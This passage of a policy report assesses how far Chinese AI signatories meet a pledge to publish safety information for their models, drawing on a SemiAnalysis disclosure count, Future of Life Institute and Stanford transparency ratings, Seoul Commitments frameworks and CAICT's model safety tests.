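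The available ratings overlap with item five to varying degrees, and they leave out about half of the original signatories. None of the ratings described below covers Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, 360, China Mobile or China Telecom's AI subsidiary by name.

### Safety results for 857 models

The assessment that most closely matches item five is a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the count, citing Reuters. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Seven of the nine belong to groups that signed the pledge: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The other two, Moonshot and StepFun, did not sign.

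SemiAnalysis matched a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of the releases (3.6%). Only nine releases had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

The 3.6% is not a compliance rate, partly because many of the models came out before the pledge. Still, most of the models released since the pledge almost certainly had no published safety result. Even if all 31 results belonged to those models, at least half of them would have results only if the nine companies had released no more than 62 models in almost 21 months, or about seven each. Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has eight models.

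Counting releases also gives a small variant as much weight as a flagship model. If a company publishes test results only for its largest model, the smaller versions presumably count as undisclosed, so the 3.6% figure may understate how well informed users of the best-known models are. However, item five makes no exception for small models.

It doesn't explicitly require test results either, so on the lenient reading a warning in a service agreement could be enough for many of the 813 models. On the strict reading, it is hard to see how the public could learn a model's risks when researchers who looked for a safety disclosure found none. The companies may have tested these models privately, but that would count only toward item two.

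The figure for launch day is less damaging, because item five sets no deadline, so a late report like DeepSeek's on R1 still counts.

### The AI Safety Index

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade leading AI companies on safety. The December 2025 and July 2026 editions of its *AI Safety Index* both cover Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The experts grade six areas from A+ to F, and the overall grade is the average. Risk Assessment and Information Sharing are the areas most relevant to disclosure. For comparison, the table includes Anthropic, which came first both times.

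| Company | Edition | Overall | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | December 2025 | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2026 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | December 2025 | D | D | C- | No |
| DeepSeek | July 2026 | F | F | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | December 2025 | D- | D | D+ | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | July 2026 | D- | F | D | No |
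| Anthropic | December 2025 | C+ | B | A- | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |

All three signatories got worse grades for both kinds of disclosure in July. Some of the drop probably reflects stricter grading or changes in the panel, since Anthropic's grades in the same two areas also fell. Another likely reason is that Risk Assessment covers a company's current flagship model, so a good report no longer helps the grade once the company replaces that model without publishing a new report. That seems fair as a test of item five, which applies to each model.

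The grades for Current Harms, which depend largely on how models perform in safety tests, rose for two of the companies, Zhipu (from D to C-) and Alibaba (from D+ to C-). The comparison is imperfect because the institute had added two indicators to this area, but it suggests that a company's models can become safer while its disclosures get worse.

The six indicators in the Risk Assessment category cover only tests for dangerous capabilities, the methods used to bring out those capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. An Anthropic model card gave the reviewers a demanding standard of comparison. It has 122 pages, including 36 on frontier risks alone, according to an evidence table from the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*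 (2025).

DeepSeek's jailbreak tests fit none of the six indicators well. In December the Future of Life Institute was still urging DeepSeek to publish "basic model evaluations", although the *Nature* paper, with its long safety report, had come out almost two months before the cut-off for evidence. The D therefore understates how much DeepSeek had disclosed about R1's ordinary limitations and risks, but it more accurately reflects the omission of tests for dangerous capabilities.

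Half of the ten indicators in Information Sharing cover whether a company has joined or responded to something, although the category's name sounds even closer to item five. Examples include endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met and completing the institute's own survey. A company could therefore publish an excellent model card for every release and still get a poor grade in this category.

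The survey is relevant to the governance duty because the institute publishes the answers in full. The 2026 version had 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and safety teams. Zhipu answered in both editions, and in December the institute credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond either time, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that xAI and Mistral also ignored the latest survey. Filling in a foreign nonprofit's questionnaire is an easy way to disclose safety measures, though item five does not require it.

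The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice because it relies mainly on public information. This is a serious weakness in a safety index, but it matters much less here because item five is about what companies make public.

The grades may also be too generous to the three signatories. In December, reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic regulation requires, including content labels and incident reporting. In July, the institute said that the ratings of all three largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own initiative.

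### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. It covered Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, assessing Alibaba on Qwen3 and DeepSeek on R1. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, both below the average of 40. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

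The index covers many subjects that the pledge does not mention, such as how developers acquire training data, so Alibaba's 26 points do not mean 26% compliance with item five. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and eight other companies in the index disclose none of the key information on environmental impact, including energy and water use. Item five does not cover this information.

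Alibaba and DeepSeek may also have lost points by not submitting their own reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven developers that submitted reports on their own models. Stanford's team wrote the reports for the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic. A developer that writes its own report can point to documents the researchers might otherwise miss.

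Alibaba and DeepSeek both scored below average on the index despite releasing open weights, which supports the view that open weights are a poor substitute for documentation. DeepSeek scored six points higher than Alibaba. This is consistent with the documents each company published in 2025, but the gap is too small to mean much.

### Compliance with the Seoul Commitments

Under the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had also each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In October 2025, AI Frontiers concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments.

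The finding still held in December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese. That left eight of the twenty Seoul signatories without one, so the three Chinese companies and five from other countries had broken their promise.

The evidence about Zhipu conflicts. One of the Future of Life Institute's evidence tables credits it with a published framework that it was still implementing. This is probably an error, or perhaps a generous reading of Zhipu's survey answers. In its December index, the institute urged Zhipu to make its full framework public, and the July 2026 index, released 17 months after the deadline, says that Zhipu has no published framework.

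Zhipu did not break item five just by missing the Seoul deadline, but it lacked the kind of document that would have met much of the governance duty. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published framework in July 2026 either.

### Whether the ratings apply foreign standards

A defender of the signatories could object that these ratings hold Chinese companies to rules they never accepted. The AI Safety Index gives credit for plans to address existential risk and for tests of how much a model helps an attacker, and the AIIA pledge requires neither. Chinese oversight also relies less on public documents. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, cites an interview with the Chinese AI governance scholar Zhang Linghan, according to which frontier AI regulation in China depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely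 reports to the government. A company that is open with regulators but publishes little would therefore look worse in a foreign index than it deserves.

The objection is valid for the overall grades. All three signatories got an F for Existential Safety in both editions, which lowered their averages for reasons that have little to do with item five. It would be unfair to cite DeepSeek's overall F as proof that it broke the AIIA pledge.

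This objection is much weaker against the parts of the ratings that concern disclosure. Being frank with regulators does not satisfy item five, which calls for public disclosure. Some indicators are also close to item five's wording. For example, the AI Safety Index covers whether companies are transparent about how they manage risk, which is nearly the same as the governance duty. The pledge as a whole also resembles foreign ones, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted. The SemiAnalysis count records only whether a safety result exists for a given model, so it does not depend on a particular theory of frontier risk.

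In July 2026 the AI Safety Index ranked Zhipu and Alibaba above xAI, and France's Mistral came last, so the index doesn't simply favour Western companies either. The institute gives reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they don't judge everything by American and European practice. The panel includes Zeng Yi, whom AI Frontiers lists among the leaders of CnAISDA, the network behind the updated version of the pledge.

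### CAICT's own tests

CAICT's tests are a domestic assessment by the organization that drafted the pledge. They measure how models behave, not what companies disclose, but they give some idea of what the companies could have told the public.

In July 2025 CAICT released safety evaluations of 15 models, ChinAI reports. The tests concerned the security of models that write code. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China reports that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

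CAICT anonymized most of its results, but it rated only four of the 15 models below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high. Alibaba's own report on Qwen3 would not help a customer identify which ones.

CAICT sometimes names a model. With Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content risk. It also reported a more alarming result, that harmful output from a reasoning model had risen by 200% under attempts to provoke it. But it identified that model only as a domestic one released in 2025, so readers can't act on the result.

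The hallucination results have the same problem, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that they varied widely among the 15 models tested.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise the results. The certificates would at least name the companies, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register, and a certificate may show only that a model passed. Concordia AI runs tests that don't depend on developers' publications. In August 2026, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, so the information companies leave out is probably becoming more important.

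The government may eventually take over part of this work. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have started building a state-led benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.
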